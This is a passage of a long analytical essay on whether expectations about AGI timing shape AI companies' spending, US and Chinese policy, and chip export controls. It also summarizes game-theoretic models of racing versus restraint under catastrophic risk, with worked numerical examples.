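By late 2025 the yield on those American bonds had risen to about 2.5 percent. By the same arithmetic, a rise of one percentage point would require the chance of a boom or a catastrophe to have risen from zero to 26 percent. Government deficits and central banks' bond sales are more ordinary explanations. Heavy borrowing to build data centers is another, and it would raise rates even if the builders expected only good business.

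In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked for more direct evidence in bond yields around the releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. If a release made investors expect transformative AI sooner, long-term yields should have risen. On average they fell, and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard theory, that means investors came to expect slower growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. The finding is suggestive at best, because there were few releases and other news arrived in the same weeks, but it doesn't support the view that markets are gradually coming to expect transformative AI.

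Caleb Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models competition to own capital before AGI arrives and finds that it pushes interest rates up even further. This addresses the objection to the whole approach that people who expect AGI might save more, because whoever owns capital when it arrives could own most of what follows. If owning capital brings a claim on future AI labor, nobody will hold an ordinary bond unless it pays a lot more. In the main scenarios, one-year rates reach 10 to 16 percent, far above actual real rates. Without this competition, they would be about 3 percent.

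So investors as a group do not seem to share the companies' forecasts, though they supply much of the companies' money. They can invest without believing the forecasts, since someone who buys Anthropic's shares may be betting that its coding tools will sell.

### Other explanations for the same spending

Current revenue explains a good deal of AI companies' spending. Amodei said that he looks at the revenue curve when buying data centers, and that without revenue an AI company could neither raise money nor sign next year's compute deals. Jassy justified Amazon's budget by pointing to customers. Revenue plays the role of interim returns in the race models, except that it funds the race as well as rewarding it.

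But Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research on future models, and $2.4 billion on the computing that served its customers. Research therefore accounted for four-fifths of the total. In February, Amodei had used half as a round figure for this share. A company that cared only about today's sales would not spend this way, but one that cared about next year's sales might, since customers can leave for a better model at short notice.

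Supply shortages also hold spending below what some companies might choose. When Patel asked about much larger orders, part of Amodei's answer was that the world could not produce that much compute. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 budget by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, so the cut did not reflect a loss of faith in AI.

Credit is starting to matter for companies that didn't need it before. Over the twelve months to September 2026, the four big builders' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell 70 percent from a year earlier to $62 billion. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. None of these companies can keep doubling its budget out of its own profits, so their spending will depend partly on what lenders believe.

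OpenAI has already reached this limit. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the company's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, nearly 20 percent below target, and that the company was struggling to raise $20 billion. That week its president, Greg Brockman, told staff to judge projects by "time-discounted revenue" and to aim for results in six months instead of two years.

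Companies rarely adopt a higher discount rate so openly. The obvious reading is that a shortage of money shortened OpenAI's window while its technical forecasts did not change. Brockman gave a different reason, saying that two years is an eternity in AI. Someone who expects an automated researcher by March 2028 might well avoid starting a project that would finish at the end of that year, because the new system could redo it in a fraction of the time. On that reading, a short AGI timeline makes a company *less* patient with its ordinary projects. Either way, Brockman exempted the race itself, saying OpenAI would keep paying to stay at the frontier and would still make some long-term bets, such as drug development.

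The influence of rivals' spending may be the hardest to measure, because all the leading companies raised their budgets at about the same time. Amodei described Anthropic's purchases as comparable to those of the biggest players, which is consistent with trying to keep pace with them. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as relying on a plan to have AI improve AI, and as warning that Anthropic will lose to its competitors if it fails to do so. A company with that fear has a reason to spend heavily whatever date it forecasts.

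### Forecasts as a sales pitch

All of this assumes that the leaders believe their own forecasts, but they might announce early dates to attract money. The companies that depend most on outside investors, OpenAI and Anthropic, do give shorter forecasts than Google, which can pay for most of its research from advertising. Meta also funds its own research and has said that superintelligence is in sight, but it was trying to hire expensive researchers at the time.

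The pattern has a more innocent explanation, which is that people who expect AGI soon are the ones who found companies to build it. Amodei told Patel that he already gave the idea about a 50 percent chance in 2019, before there was much money to be had for saying so. And a pure salesman would hardly volunteer that being wrong by one year could destroy the company. (Then again, an investor might like to hear both that the prize is near and that the management is careful.)

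Comparing what companies tell different audiences is a better test of their beliefs than judging how sincere they sound. An American company can owe its shareholders damages for a materially false statement in a prospectus, but faces far less legal risk for one made on a podcast. Anthropic kept in its prospectus the plan for AI to speed up AI research, which suggests that the belief is real. But Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentions the danger of human extinction only briefly there and treats most problems of controlling AI as routine, as if to sound like a normal company. The incentive to impress investors may therefore affect which beliefs executives mention more than it affects the dates they give. As Brockman's memo suggests, it can even lead a company preparing to go public to talk more about next quarter's revenue.

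No study seems to have separated these explanations. In their work on discount rates, Gormsen and Huber compared what executives said on conference calls with what their firms invested afterward. A researcher could do the same with AGI dates, using internal forecasts that a court case or leak has made public. The most useful cases would be those where something unrelated to the technology changed, such as a late chip delivery or a failed funding round. If two companies revised their dates by the same amount and only the one with money raised its budget, the date could not be the whole explanation. This would be hard to study because only about ten companies are near the frontier, and they all get the same news on the same day.

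## Do governments' AI programs follow what their leaders expect?

Governments don't publish their expectations about AGI, so outsiders have to infer them from speeches, plans and budgets. American and Chinese leaders both describe AI as a contest they must win. But their main public plans give no date for AGI, and most of what the two governments do about AI would make sense even if AGI were decades away.

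### What is Washington racing for?

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that this was the first of its 32 recommendations. The commission wanted the Pentagon to give the project top priority but didn't propose a budget.

Congress created no such program over the next year. The commission's top recommendation in its 2025 report was a single agency for export controls and sanctions. According to Lokmat Times' *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, the commission put a recommendation on AI and other advanced technologies in a classified annex. The public therefore can't tell whether the commission still wanted an AGI project.

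Public spending is a poor guide to what American officials expect from AI, because companies already spend so much on it. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 percent of American output a year, which would be about $120 billion today. The four biggest builders of data centers planned to spend six times that in 2026. An official who expected AGI in two years might reasonably decide that the government should speed up permits, keep chips out of China, and let companies pay for the data centers.

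Officials have disagreed about how soon AGI will arrive. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former adviser on AI, said in a March 2025 interview that something like AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's term. In August 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI under Trump, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had effectively disproved. David Sacks, who led the Trump administration's AI policy, wrote that predictions of a rapid leap to AGI had been wrong.

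A month earlier, the same White House had published its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. The plan says that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. A country can win customers and set standards this year, with today's models. Officials who doubt that AGI is near can therefore still see a prize that would come soon enough to matter to them, so their talk of a race doesn't count against the claim that beliefs about timing affect willingness to race.

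Later federal programs follow the same pattern. In November 2025, Trump ordered the Department of Energy to start the Genesis Mission, which connects government supercomputers and scientific data so that AI can speed up research. In the order, he compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but the department's goal was to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, not to build AGI. In July 2025, the Pentagon had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Their combined maximum is about a tenth of one percent of what the four big builders planned to spend in 2026. A defense law passed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to set up a committee to study AGI.

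By late 2026, American talk about AI had changed. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, summarizes American thinking as a belief that the first nation to reach true superintelligence wins everything. In November, Trump said superintelligence "may be too super" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). The most visible result so far has been talks with China about limits. Officials may now expect a decisive advantage soon, but they have not publicly announced a crash program to get it.

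### What Beijing's plans ask for

China's main AI policy is the "AI+" initiative, which the State Council, the country's cabinet, set out in August 2025. It aims to put AI into factories, laboratories, public services and government offices. The targets are for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and to be everywhere by 2035, according to *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati's commentary for the German research institute MERICS. Arcesati reads these targets as signals to officials and firms about where to direct their efforts, not as real quotas.

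The dates are weak evidence of when Beijing expects any particular technology, because Chinese planning runs in five-year steps and the Communist Party had already set a modernization milestone for 2035 back in 2017.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026 and running to 2030, mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan. It mentions AGI only in a call to explore ways of developing it, and the government's 2026 work report doesn't mention AGI at all. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, Johanna Costigan infers that Beijing sees AGI as a longer-term goal, worth exploring over five years but not urgent enough for an annual work report. This is plausible, but it rests on very few words, and the Chinese term translated as AGI can also mean general-purpose AI.

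Xi Jinping also described AI in economic terms when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. According to 央视网's *联播+丨面对AI时代之问 习近平以三喻作答* (2026), the state broadcaster's account of the speech, he called AI a new engine of economic growth and compared it to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Chinese officials do use urgent language, but about an industrial revolution that has already begun, much as the American plan is about a market that already exists. *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the Party journal *Qiushi*, places China in the first tier of AI development and at a "critical window".

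The largest sums of public money have gone to chips and to the AI industry in general.

| Source of money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National chip fund, third round | $47 billion | Making chips in China |
| Further chip subsidies, reported but not confirmed | Up to 500 billion yuan (about $70 billion) | Making chips in China |
| Bank of China, 2025 to 2029 | 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) | Chips, data, algorithms, robots, biomanufacturing and new materials |
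| National AI "megaproject" | $300 million | Dozens of small research projects |

The Bank of China's plan averages $28 billion a year, about 4 percent of what the four American companies planned to spend in 2026. Much of it is loans and insurance, and state banks tend to avoid risky research. China's government launched its first chip fund in 2014, nine years before its top leaders first used the term for AGI in public. So the effort to make chips can't have begun as a response to short AGI timelines, although they could be a reason to expand it.

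### Is AGI central to China's strategy, or far off?

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, staged a debate in early 2025 between a believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a skeptic. Part of the believer's evidence is that the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for developing AGI in spring 2023. The skeptic replies that a *People's Daily* article soon explained the term as AI that can do many tasks, and described it as at an early stage. When the industry ministry invited projects under the AGI heading, it grouped them with the metaverse and asked for data centers with 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

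The skeptic also points out that Chinese regulators made Baidu wait months for permission to release its chatbot to the public, which a government desperate to be first would probably not have done. ChinaTalk concludes that the skeptic has the better case on government policy and finds no clear evidence that senior officials expect AGI soon.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke report in The Wire China that most of Beijing's influential advisers see current AI methods as a promising step toward AGI, but probably not enough to reach it. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on efficiency, adoption and robots instead, partly because of official policy and partly because they lack chips.

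*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson 2025), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, argues that China's government is pursuing AGI as well as the adoption of AI. The national AI plan of 2017 already listed general AI models and theory as a research goal. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the science ministry backed a new institute devoted to AGI. The city promised in 2023 to explore new paths toward AGI, and Shanghai announced an AGI program in April 2025. That month Xi told the Politburo to seize the opportunity and win the advantage in AI. Johnson argues that adoption and frontier research support each other, because adoption brings growth and legitimacy while research gives China control of the technology. A policy document about adoption is therefore not evidence that the government lacks interest in AGI.

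That last point is right, and the institutes and city programs exist. But Johnson sometimes infers AGI goals from texts that don't mention AGI. For example, he says that a 2018 speech by Xi presupposed AGI ambitions "even if the term itself was not used". He also says that AI+ "effectively" made applied AGI a national benchmark, although its headline targets are about how widely people use AI.

More recent work gives Johnson some support. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. Another 2026 essay in The Wire China argues that it is a mistake to infer from Beijing's focus on adoption that China is not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming. The essay starts from the release of two very strong Chinese models, Kimi K3 and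 GLM 5.2, but these show what Chinese companies can do and are only indirect evidence of what the government expects.

The two readings are more compatible than they look, because a government can consider AGI important without expecting it soon. Johnson's evidence is mostly about how important officials think AGI is, while the skeptics' evidence is mostly about when officials expect it. If officials think that AGI matters but that today's methods won't reach it, then they should be funding many modest research projects and holding off on one enormous cluster. China has roughly done this, and its program includes AI modeled on the brain and AI that learns through a robot body.

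Beliefs about how much a country gains by finishing first could lead to the same spending. Yu Xiaohui, who heads a state research institute that advises on technology policy, wrote *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (2026) for *Qiushi*. Yu tells officials that bigger models bring diminishing returns and that Chinese teams can often catch up within one or two generations of models. Yu adds that the best models now improve every few weeks instead of every few months. If Yu is right, finishing second would put China at most a few months behind, so it has little reason to spend money on finishing first, even if AGI is only two years away.

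In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of reports from the Shanghai conference (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Loke argues that Xi's emphasis on open models, which anyone can download, implicitly rejects the idea that a lead of a few months is decisive. Beijing's restraint might therefore reflect doubt about a decisive advantage rather than a belief that AGI is far off.

### DeepSeek and Alibaba are not the government

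The boldest Chinese statements about AGI come from companies. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has called AGI the company's destination. Eddie Wu of Alibaba has said that AGI is certain and that superintelligence is the final goal. In early 2025 Alibaba committed $52.4 billion over three years to computing infrastructure, more than it had invested in the previous decade. Other executives are more cautious, such as Baidu's Robin Li, who has said that today's best AI is far from AGI.

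Johnson cites Wu's words and the success of DeepSeek's R1 model as signs that the Party-state now considers AGI attainable. This inference is weak because a cloud company that talks up AGI is advertising what it sells, and because American officials doubted AGI in the same year that American executives were predicting it. Liang met the premier, Li Qiang, in early 2025, and they reportedly discussed the official work report. According to ChinaTalk's skeptic, that report promoted wider use of large models and AI-equipped phones and showed no sign of a push for AGI.

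However, it is getting harder to separate companies from the state. Alvin Wang Graylin, another contributor to the reports from Shanghai, writes that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and that its value depends on expected government support. Central and local governments are also seeking shares in other start-ups. State ownership makes DeepSeek's research better evidence about the state's plans than it was in 2024, but it doesn't show that officials share Liang's timeline, since a government might buy a stake in a successful company for many reasons.

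Graylin also found that Chinese labs tend to define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Someone with that definition could expect AGI fairly soon without expecting anyone to use it to dominate the world. In November 2026 jacquesthibs similarly described Chinese AI companies as starting to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

### When Beijing could buy better chips

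China would probably spend little on AI even if the whole Politburo expected AGI in 2028, because American export controls keep the best chips out of the country. The believer in ChinaTalk's debate argues that China would build giant clusters if it had the chips. The skeptic answers that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them across small and often idle data centers.

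How an actor divides a scarce resource is better evidence of its priorities than how much it has. Judging by how its AI chips were divided in early 2025, China did not seem to be in a hurry to build AGI. But the chips belonged to many owners, and many were less powerful than American ones and hard to connect in large numbers. Under its new five-year plan, China is trying to reduce wasted computing power by linking data centers in a national network and exploring "ultra-large" clusters. Sending work to idle machines helps every user, so the network alone is not evidence of a push for AGI.

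A better test came when the shortage eased. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, which had previously been allowed to buy only much weaker chips. Beijing responded by limiting imports to protect its own chipmakers, according to Brookings. Graylin cites congressional projections that China will be able to make a chip as good as the H200 in 2028. A government that expected a decisive advantage to go to whoever reached AGI by 2028 should have bought every H200 it could get. Limiting imports makes more sense for a government thinking about the 2030s.

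This is probably the best evidence that Beijing does not expect a decisive advantage soon, but it has weaknesses. Arcesati describes a mixed strategy in which China allows controlled use of foreign chips for the most advanced work, so the leading labs may not have lacked chips. Graylin reports that they also train models on even better Nvidia chips in data centers abroad. And Beijing may have feared that Washington would cut off the supply again once Chinese companies depended on it.

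### Export controls as a bet on the date

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls hold back Chinese AI for some years, but they also reduce American companies' sales and give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Whether the controls help the United States overall depends on when its lead will matter most.

Suppose American computing power is always 100, and China would have 50 if it could buy chips freely. Under export controls, China starts at 15 but gains 5 a year as its own chip industry grows, so it reaches 50 after seven years and then exceeds it. These numbers are invented to illustrate the argument.

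| AGI arrives after | China without controls | China with controls | Change in the American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50 | 25 | +25 |
| 5 years | 50 | 40 | +10 |
| 7 years | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 10 years | 50 | 65 | −15 |

The controls increase the lead if AGI arrives within seven years and reduce it if AGI takes longer. Someone who thinks AGI is probably near could still oppose them. With a 70 percent chance of AGI in two years and a 30 percent chance in twenty, the average change in the lead is about −2, because China would reach 115 by year twenty. If Chinese growth stopped at 65, the average would be +13. Two people can therefore agree that AGI is likely by 2028 but disagree about the controls because they expect different amounts of Chinese growth by the 2040s.

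The table describes controls that are already working. New controls would do little if AGI is expected next year, because the chips already installed in China would keep running. Google assumes its servers last six years. By that estimate, a chip sold to China in 2026 will be near the end of its useful life by 2032, so the sale does little direct harm if AGI is expected in 2040.

In a January 2025 essay supporting chip export controls, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. He argued that if China could not get millions of chips by then, the United States and its allies might take a commanding and lasting lead. According to Graylin, supporters of the controls similarly say that keeping China behind until 2028 gains valuable time.

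On the other side, Sacks and Nvidia's Jensen Huang have argued for selling more American chips abroad so that other countries keep building on American technology. This makes sense for someone who, like Sacks, doubts a sudden leap to AGI and expects a long contest for customers. Graylin reports that critics argue China's workarounds, such as training abroad and more efficient software, will be permanent, while Washington can change its controls at any time. He thinks the controls are "working narrowly while losing ground more broadly".

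If AGI is far off, the controls on training chips may also be aimed at the wrong target. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, the same commission that called for an AGI project, warns that even if the controls succeed, China may still gain an advantage in industrial AI. Chinese factories can run open models on modest hardware and collect data that nobody else has.

Whether the controls backfire also depends on what China would have done without them. If it would have built its own chip industry just as quickly, the controls cost the United States sales but do not speed up China's progress, and the last row of the table is wrong. China's 2014 chip fund and its reluctance to import H200s both suggest that it wants self-reliance anyway. But Loke traces much of the current drive to American sanctions on the telecom company ZTE in 2018, after which Xi told scientists that China could not get core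 technologies by buying or begging for them. The later import limits may also be a result of the controls, since a country that has lost its supply once has good reason not to depend on it again.

### Did the controls follow the forecasts?

The first broad controls came before ChatGPT existed and before most forecasters expected AGI soon. A news article excerpted in Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?* describes a planning exercise that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, held in 2022. Officials considered how an AI arms race with China might go, including trade wars, real wars and "possibly even the arrival of AGI". Sullivan then chose tight controls. In that year's survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 2060.

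That September, Sullivan said publicly that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. Such a lead is useful in many possible futures, so the policy didn't require a belief that AGI was near, though that belief may still have influenced some officials. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the chip controls partly to AI safety researchers who had identified computing power as something governments could regulate, and to a later fear that China would reach AGI first.

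Forecasters' timelines then became much shorter, but the US government loosened its chip controls. Trump allowed Nvidia to resume sales of a weaker chip, the H20, in July 2025 and approved the H200 in December. If officials had been following outside forecasts, we would expect them to have tightened the controls.

Officials' own beliefs fit the timing claim better. An administration that took AGI seriously tightened the controls, and one whose advisers called imminent AGI a distraction relaxed them. But the advisers, Krishnan and Sacks, said this in August 2025, after the first relaxation, so they may have been defending a decision the president had made for other reasons. Nvidia had lobbied hard for the sales, and the US was negotiating with China over trade. Phenomenal World (2025) reports that former officials from Trump's first term protested in a letter to the commerce secretary, while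 some China hawks assumed the White House wanted concessions in return.

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Sullivan and Tal Feldman advise testing each policy against several possible futures instead of relying on a single forecast. They write that whether China races will depend partly on how Beijing judges the pace of AI and the difficulty of catching up. Export controls directly affect Beijing's view of how hard it is to catch up. They could persuade Beijing that the race is not worth entering or, as with the follower who can still overtake, that it should start working on a different route.

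### What two countries can show

The United States and China differ in their access to chips, their private funding and how much their governments direct the economy. Any of these differences could explain why the United States has enormous AI clusters and China has a plan for spreading AI through factories. Comparing totals for only two countries cannot separate these causes.

The chip shortage makes the absence of a giant cluster weaker evidence that Beijing does not expect AGI soon. For a rough calculation, suppose an observer starts with even odds that Beijing expects AGI soon, and thinks a government that doesn't expect it might have a 95 percent chance of not building a giant cluster. If chips were plentiful, a government that did expect AGI soon might have only a 10 percent chance of not building one, so seeing no cluster would raise the probability that Beijing does not expect AGI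 soon from 50 percent to 90. With a shortage, even a government that expected AGI soon might have a 60 percent chance of not building one, so seeing no cluster would raise the probability only to 61 percent.

Large AI projects are harder to hide than small ones. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips draws about 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes, and it needs suppliers, power lines and cooling that competitors may notice or that may show up in satellite images. A few hundred researchers working on a new method would be much easier to hide. The lack of a visible Manhattan Project for AI in either country is therefore decent evidence against a huge secret cluster, but weak evidence against a secret research program.

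Officials also tailor what they say to their audience. Articles in *Qiushi* are more informative than speeches to foreigners, since Party officials read them for guidance. Yu's May 2026 article there favored applications and efficiency, which suggests that Beijing's emphasis on adoption is at least partly sincere.

Changes within one country are more useful evidence than differences between the two, and such a change may be under way in China. ChinaTalk's editors said in 2025 that they would reconsider if the government began concentrating resources radically while changing its tone. jacquesthibs reports that in November 2026 *Qiushi* warned that AI could threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion", a much stronger statement than Chinese officials had usually made. This may be only the journal's own view. If China's leaders now expect an intelligence explosion soon and want to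 reach it first, a few frontier projects should start getting a larger share of the country's scarce chips, even if the total supply doesn't grow.

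## Does expecting a dangerous prize soon lead to racing or to restraint?

An actor that expects AGI soon expects both the prize and the danger soon, so it has reason to hurry and reason to slow down. Which reason is stronger depends largely on whether the danger goes away when one actor stops, and on whether the others can see that the actor has stopped.

### A near prize and a near danger

For an actor with no rivals, a nearer AGI date moves the expected value of an AGI project further from zero but doesn't change its sign, because discounting shrinks the prize and the catastrophe in the same proportion. Suppose the project has an 80 percent chance of producing a prize the actor values at 1,000 and a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe it values at −3,000. The project's expected value is 200. At a discount rate of 10 percent, that is worth 74 today if AGI is ten years away and 164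 if it is two years away. If the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent, the expected value is −200, which is worth −74 today at ten years and −164 at two.

A nearer date also leaves less time for safety work, which can turn a good gamble into a bad one. Suppose AGI built today would certainly cause a catastrophe, and each year of research removes 18 percent of the remaining risk. The risk falls to 67 percent after two years and 14 percent after ten. If success is worth 1,000 and a catastrophe is worth −1,500, AGI in ten years has a present value of 243, while AGI in two years has a present value of −553. An actor that found it could finish in two years would do better to wait. But if it has a rival, the rival might build AGI in two years anyway.

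### When someone else will build it anyway

The finance researcher David Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a catastrophe that would hit everyone has no bearing on the decision to move first. Let V be the value of a safe AGI, p the chance that it is safe, D the harm that a catastrophe does to each side and I the cost of deploying. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

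- Moving first: pV − (1 − p)D − I
- Letting the rival move first: −(1 − p)D

A catastrophe does an actor the same harm whether the actor or its rival causes it, so the D term is the same in both lines and cancels. Moving first is therefore better whenever V is greater than I/p, however large D is.

Suppose p is 0.6, I is 30 and D is 150. Each side would rather lead than follow if the prize is worth more than 50, but the leader expects to profit only if it is worth more than 150. With a prize of 100, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower expects to lose 60, so both try to lead. Tan calls the range between 50 and 150 the "suicide region". If the catastrophe were ten times as harmful, the leader would need a prize of 1,050 to break even, but each side would still deploy for any prize above 50.

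The danger has a small restraining effect through p, because a prize that will probably not be safe is worth less. Tan also assumes that safety improves with research time. At the rate in the example above, rivals would deploy after two years of safety work only if the prize were worth at least 91, but after five years a prize worth 47 would be enough.

Fear of a catastrophe can speed up the race if each side thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Suppose D, the harm from a catastrophe, is 1,500, and an actor gives its own AGI a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's a 50 percent chance. Moving first reduces the expected harm by 150, five times the cost of deploying, so the actor would rather lead than follow even if the prize were worthless. Tan attributes this motive to the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

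The argument's weak point is that Tan calculates the follower's payoff by assuming the rival will deploy. If both held back, each would get 0, which is better than losing 30 or 60. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way. The result therefore applies to an actor that believes its rival is about to deploy, and it doesn't rule out an agreement that neither will deploy.

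Tan also finds that waiting becomes sensible again if reliable monitoring shows that the rival will be unable to deploy for a long time. The choice then depends more on when the rival can deploy than on when the actor can. But if monitoring showed that the rival was close, it could set off a sprint, as in other models of preemption.

Companies can face a similar problem. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, the share that goes to speed grows with the number of firms. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

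A simplified example shows how that can happen. Suppose five firms are racing to build AGI, AGI has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which each of them loses 200, and a safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner. Winning the race is then worth −20 on average. A firm that stays in has a one in five chance of winning and expects to lose 68, but it would expect to lose 80 if it left and the risk stayed the same. In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda likewise says that a catastrophe would hit the firms whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

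Unlike Tan, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that one firm can sometimes slow the others by making a believable commitment to move more cautiously. Its competitors then have less need for speed, and all the firms may end up better off. They also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because the firms put some of the extra resources into safety.

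### When stopping ends the danger

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume instead that firms risk a disaster only while they push the technology further. Once they stop, they are safe and keep earning money from what they have already built.

Consider a firm whose rival has stopped for good. It earns π a year. Scaling up its technology raises its profit at a yearly rate g and brings a disaster, which would end all profits, at a yearly rate λ. If it stops now, its future profits are worth π/r, where r is the discount rate. Suppose it continues for a short time t before stopping:

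- It earns πt in the meantime.
- Its later profits, worth π/r, grow by a proportion gt.
- It loses a proportion λt of their value to the risk of disaster and rt to the delay.

Adding these up, the gain from continuing is

πt + (π/r)(g − λ − r)t = (π/r)(g − λ)t

The profit earned in the meantime exactly offsets the loss from delay, so the discount rate r remains only in the factor π/r, which is always positive. It therefore affects how much is at stake but not which choice is better. The firm continues only as long as the growth in profit, g, exceeds the disaster rate, λ.

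For example, suppose the firm earns 100 a year, scaling raises its earnings by 30 percent a year, and the disaster rate is 20 percent a year. Another month of scaling is worth about 8 at a discount rate of 10 percent and about 17 at 5 percent. If the disaster rate were 40 percent, the firm should stop scaling at either discount rate.

If AI progress doubles in speed, so that each year brings twice the profit growth and twice the danger, g and λ both double and the rule's comparison between them doesn't change. The firm stops at the same level of technology, only sooner. In this model, a nearer date leads to restraint only if it comes with more danger for the same profit.

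When two active firms see each other's decisions immediately, neither continues past the point where it would stop if an equally advanced rival stood still. Each firm knows that if it stops there, the other will see this and stop too.

Competition can make firms stop much later. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the disaster rate starts at 20 percent a year and rises steadily. If the firms always split the market equally, better technology raises profit by 30 percent a year, and they stop after about one year, with a 22 percent chance that a disaster has happened by then. If a firm can also win customers by getting ahead, better technology raises its profit by 80 percent a year when the two are level. The firms may then continue for about three and a half years, by which time the chance that a disaster has happened is 78 percent.

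All of this depends on the danger ending when the firms stop. If they have to go on living with the technology's risk, stopping only prevents that risk from growing. The firm's future profits are then worth π/(r + λ), and it stops when g falls to

λ′/(r + λ)

where λ′ is the yearly increase in the disaster rate. Suppose that increase is 5 percentage points and the discount rate is 10 percent. A firm facing a disaster rate of 10 percent stops when its profit growth falls to 25 percent. One facing a rate of 40 percent continues until growth falls to 10 percent, because it has less of a future to protect. Greater danger therefore prolongs the race, as long as the danger isn't growing faster too. Impatience prolongs it as well, since r no longer cancels.

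### Slow news and distrust

AI companies can't immediately tell whether a competitor has stopped training a new model. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume that news of a stop reaches the rival after a random delay. The firm that stops first falls behind, and the danger continues, until its rival finds out and stops too.

If the news is too slow, both firms racing forever becomes an equilibrium, although stopping together can still be one. In an example where g and λ are constant, this happens when news arrives at a yearly rate below

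rg/(λ − g + b)

where b is the rate at which a rival's progress reduces a firm's profits. The discount rate matters here because a firm that stops first pays the cost now and gets the benefit later, when its rival follows.

With a disaster rate of 100 percent a year, g at 50 percent, b at 25 percent and r at 10 percent, firms can tolerate an average delay of up to 15 years. Doubling the discount rate halves that limit. The limit is this long because a disaster is almost certain within a few years if the firms keep racing, so even a small chance that the rival will follow makes stopping worthwhile. If the disaster rate is 55 percent and b is 5 percent, the limit falls to two years. Even when news arrives quickly, each firm would prefer the other to stop first, so both may keep racing longer than they otherwise would.

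Distrust can do more harm than slow news. Suppose each firm thinks the other might be of a kind that never stops, whatever happens. In the example with the 15-year limit, and with an average delay of two years, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is rational:

- Below 9 percent, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, rational firms may either stop at once or race forever.
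- Above 17 percent, racing forever becomes less likely as trust grows. At even odds, the chance that two rational firms do so is at most 4 percent.

When trust is low, learning sooner whether a rival has stopped can make it harder for firms to stop racing. If each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, they can still stop together when this news takes an average of three years to arrive. They can't when it takes one year, because each would rather keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Stopping together becomes possible again when the average delay is below about six months, because a firm that stops first can then expect a rational rival to follow quickly.

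### When a moratorium is in a state's own interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two equally capable states that each choose between racing to superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) and pausing to make it safe. In the model, there is a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe for both states if a racing state wins, and no chance if a pausing state wins. The 15 percent figure is based on surveys of AI researchers.

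Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 0. Suppose a catastrophe means a loss of 2 for each state, twice the value of a safe win.

| What happens | My expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Both of us pause | 0.50 |
| I race, my rival pauses | 0.45 |
| Both of us race | 0.13 |
| My rival races, I pause | −0.06 |

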